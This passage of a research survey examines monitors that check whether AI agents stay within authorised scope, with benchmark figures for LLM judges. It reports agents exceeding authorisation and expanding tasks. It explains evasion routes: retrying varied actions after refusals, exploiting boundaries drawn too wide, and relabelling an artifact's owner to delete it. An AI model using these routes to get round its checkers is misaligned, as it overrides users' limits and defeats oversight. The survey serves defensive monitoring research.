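Cao and colleagues kept only tasks in which at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut, so these rates do not estimate how often agents drift in ordinary use. A person who reviewed 20 tasks judged the permitted path feasible in only 70% of them. The timing of the drift may be more useful for designing a check. Agents tended to collect too much data in the first half of a run and to expand the task in the second half, so a program that checked only the final action would often be too late.

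### What an action is called and what it does

A program computes an action's point before the action happens, usually from its description, which can be misleading. The command "make clean", for example, normally deletes compiled files, but a script in each project determines what it removes. In one project it may remove only compiled files, and in another it may also remove a database. The text is identical in both, so the two commands get the same point, and no region can include one without the other.

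Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, make this distinction formal. For an action a in a situation S, let Req(a) be the set of effects that a monitoring program believes the action requests, and Eff(S, a) the set of effects it really has. Let P be the effects the agent may currently cause, and B a ceiling that the user fixed in advance. If the monitoring program allows only actions whose requested effects are in P, then

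Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

and nothing the agent does can exceed the ceiling. The proof is short because most of the difficulty lies in the first relation, which is an assumption. It fails if a tool does more than the monitoring program believes.

The assumption can fail for mundane reasons. In one of Muruaga's tests, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks passed because the software had classified two data-export tools as tools for writing. A rule already on the list would have blocked them if the tools had been classified correctly.

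Tools and agents also change over time. Zhang and Zhang consider a coding agent that replaces a local test program with one that sends results over a network, so a task with the same name now has a new effect. Their model therefore suspends a permission after certain changes, even if the next action looks small. They also argue that good performance should never raise the ceiling, because an agent can often produce the evidence for it. They offer proofs but no experiments.

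### Intent has no answer key

Even an exact description of an action's effects doesn't show whether the user wanted them. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) distinguishes whether an action follows the stated rules from whether it does what the user meant, which software often treats as the same question. A program can predict whether a purchase will stay under budget and check the receipt afterwards, but it can only estimate what the user meant, because no record of that exists.

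This makes a cutoff on intent hard to calibrate. Setting aside 99 build files works because someone can confirm that each one is a build file. For intent, the nearest substitute is whether users complain, and Bhatia and Neuman argue that this measures what users tolerate rather than what they intended. A user may accept an unwanted action because it turned out well, or never notice it. Bhatia and Neuman recommend reporting the estimate of intent separately from the check against the rules, and requiring more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse.

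The argument is right about certainty but probably too pessimistic about calibration. If alex says a week later that the agent should never have touched Maria's files, that objection is useful, if imperfect, evidence of what alex meant. Developers could calibrate a region to such objections, provided they described the result as a prediction of objections rather than a verified match with intent.

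An agent can also consult the user beforehand for evidence of what is authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,864 runs of 286 tasks with several models and agent programs. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when it didn't. Consulting may not have caused the difference, since agents may consult users more often on certain kinds of task. Setting the models to reason for longer barely changed the rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

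### Language models as judges

Any learned region would have to compete with language models that judge whether a proposed action matches the request. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, built a test for these models from 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen. Human annotators marked 1,000 of the actions as off-task. Some of these actions followed an attacker's instructions, some caused harm by mistake, and others were merely irrelevant to the task.

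The table gives results in percent for three ways of prompting a judge, each tested with two models from late 2025. DeAction, the researchers' own method, quickly approves clearly suitable actions and analyses the rest in several steps.

| Method | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 89.9 | 76.8 | 82.8 |
| DeAction | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.2 | 74.0 | 80.4 |
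| Task Shield | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 61.3 | 73.6 | 66.9 |
| Task Shield | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.5 | 75.8 | 66.6 |
| InferAct | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 56.0 | 70.1 | 62.3 |
| InferAct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4 | 96.0 | 64.3 |

A judge that flagged every action would have a precision of 44% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 score of 61.3%. InferAct scored barely higher. DeAction did much better, but its best version still missed almost a quarter of the off-task actions.

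Its precision would also be lower in ordinary use, where far fewer than 44% of actions are off-task. Judging from its scores, the best version flagged about 7% of the suitable actions. If one action in a hundred were off-task, it would raise roughly nine false alarms for each off-task action it caught.

Judges do better with a written scope, as Yang and colleagues also found. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft study, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) condensed each agent's role, tools and company rules into a structured profile. On 887 interactions, the F1 score for recognising out-of-scope requests rose from 8% with the agent's raw configuration to 76% with the profile. The gain was smaller on records of more than 10,000 completed runs from another benchmark, where the AUROC was 0.843 without context, 0.897 with the raw configuration and 0.949 with the profile.

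Training on difficult cases can help too. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that a leading model with the relevant policy in its instructions still let violations through in 13–15% of threatening situations and rejected about 9% of harmless requests. A separate judge, trained partly on its own mistakes (violations it had missed and permitted actions it had blocked), reduced successful violations by 40–44%. Such mistakes show where a boundary is wrong, so they would be good training examples for a learned region as well.

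A judge that works in one setting can fail in another. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested a monitor on 24 authorised actions and 24 matching unauthorised ones. When outside text in the agent's context agreed with the user, the monitor flagged 4 of the authorised actions and 21 of the unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the user, the monitor flagged all 48. Nobody has tested a learned region on the same actions as these judges, so there is no evidence about which approach makes fewer mistakes.

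### Search pressure on the boundary

All of these error rates come from fixed collections of actions or ordinary runs. An agent that searches for the best permitted action, like the one that deleted the largest accepted files first, may encounter errors much more often. Suppose the authorised concept is a disc of radius 10 and the region is slightly too large, with a radius of 10.5. A point chosen at random from the region would be outside the concept about 9% of the time. But an agent that prefers points further to the right will always choose (10.5, 0), which is outside the concept.

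If an agent prefers points further in a particular direction, its best point in a region always lies on the boundary, because from any point inside it can move a little further that way. If the region extends beyond the concept anywhere on that side, the agent may choose a point that is in the region but outside the concept.

Shrinking the region, as a conservative concept does, moves the chosen point back inside the authorised concept. With a radius of 9.5, the agent would choose (9.5, 0), and the region would still cover about 90% of the concept. In 100 dimensions, however, the same reduction would leave less than 1% of the concept's volume. It may be better to shrink the region only in the directions the agent has a reason to favour, such as towards files that free the most disk space.

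Repeated attempts create a similar problem, because an agent whose action is blocked usually receives a notice and tries something else. If a checker misses 20% of out-of-scope actions and its mistakes are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten such actions gets through. With a 2% miss rate, the chance is 18%. Real mistakes aren't independent, since similar attempts tend to fail or succeed together, but an agent can reduce this correlation by varying its attempts. Explaining each refusal, as DeAction does, helps a cooperative agent correct itself but could also help an agent that is looking for a way past the checker.

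None of the learned regions described here has been tested under this kind of pressure from an agent. *ScopeBench* (2026) offers one design for such a test, with 30 security tasks in which the agent can reach its goal only by crossing a boundary set by its instructions. Researchers could give agents the same tasks with a learned region as the only barrier, and measure how often the agents get past it.

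An agent can also get around a region defined by named attributes, even though the region's boundary is exact. An agent that may delete only alex's artifacts, but may edit the labels on any artifact, could move Maria's artifact into the permitted region by changing its owner to alex, and then delete it. The checking program therefore needs to read the owner from a record that the agent can't change.
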